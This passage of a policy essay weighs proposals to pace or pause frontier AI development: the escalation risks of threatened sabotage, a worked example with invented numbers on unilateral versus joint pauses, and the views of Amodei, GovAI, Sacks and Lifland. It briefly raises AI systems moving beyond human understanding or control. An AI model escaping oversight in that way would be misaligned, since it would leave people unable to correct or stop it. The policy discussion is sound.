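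Escalation is the other main concern. AI progress has no line that a country must not cross as clear as a missile launch. An attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, especially if the country under attack believed it had done nothing unusual. Fear of attack might also lead countries to hide and disperse their research, making any later pause harder to verify. GovAI wants governments to clarify how deterrence would apply around an intelligence explosion to avoid unexpected escalation.

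The critics seem right that threatening sabotage is too dangerous to be the main plan. But their objections also weaken the case for an unverified pause, because such threats and a pause both depend on knowing what a rival is doing. Better inspection would reduce the need to threaten sabotage.

### Whether to slow down at all

Supporters of pacing argue that it would give people more time to make AI safer. *Pacing the Frontier* describes a real risk that capabilities will quickly move beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, while each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. GovAI adds that even a modest lead in AI could become decisive in an intelligence explosion, which might provoke conflict or remove checks on whoever was ahead. Altman and Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

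Amodei wants Congress to write pacing into law, since voluntary promises don't bind every company. He suggests giving the government authority to block training runs and releases. Ya Libnan points out that there were no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject.

The strongest argument against a pause is that it would delay the benefits of advanced AI, which Amodei expects to be enormous in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year, and a three-month pause delayed this by three months. About 250,000 people would die whom AI would have saved. With eight billion people alive, the pause would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 0.003 percentage points to save as many lives on average. That is a very small reduction, so the more serious question is whether a pause would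 reduce the risk at all.

A pause could increase the risk if a less careful rival took the lead. Suppose a careful developer has a 70% chance of building superintelligence first and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, while a careless one has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is:

(0.7 × 5%) + (0.3 × 10%) = 6.5%

If the careful developer pauses alone, it might lower its own risk to 4% but also lower its chance of finishing first to 50%:

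(0.5 × 4%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 7%

The world has become slightly more dangerous. If both had waited, the careful developer would have kept its lead and the overall risk would have fallen to 5.8%, even if the careless one had learned nothing while waiting. With these invented numbers, the fear of less cautious rivals is a good argument against pausing alone and for a pause that includes them.

The US government has mostly argued for staying ahead. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Bessent describes a technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use. A lead could help, because defenders may need strong AI to find weaknesses before attackers do, but it doesn't protect a country from losing control of its own systems.

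Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry doesn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. Companies know their own models best and can respond faster than a regulator. But delaying a launch doesn't stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one.

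David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. Sacks argues that the costs would make the plan unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Congress could address much of this objection by applying the rules only to the most capable systems. However, Ya Libnan notes that smaller models also carry risks, particularly if people can download and modify them.

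Some critics think Amodei's proposals are far too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. Lifland would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

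Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If a few extra months per generation are enough to make AI safe, the United States could require that delay by law and probably stay ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and in that case no American law would be enough unless China took part.
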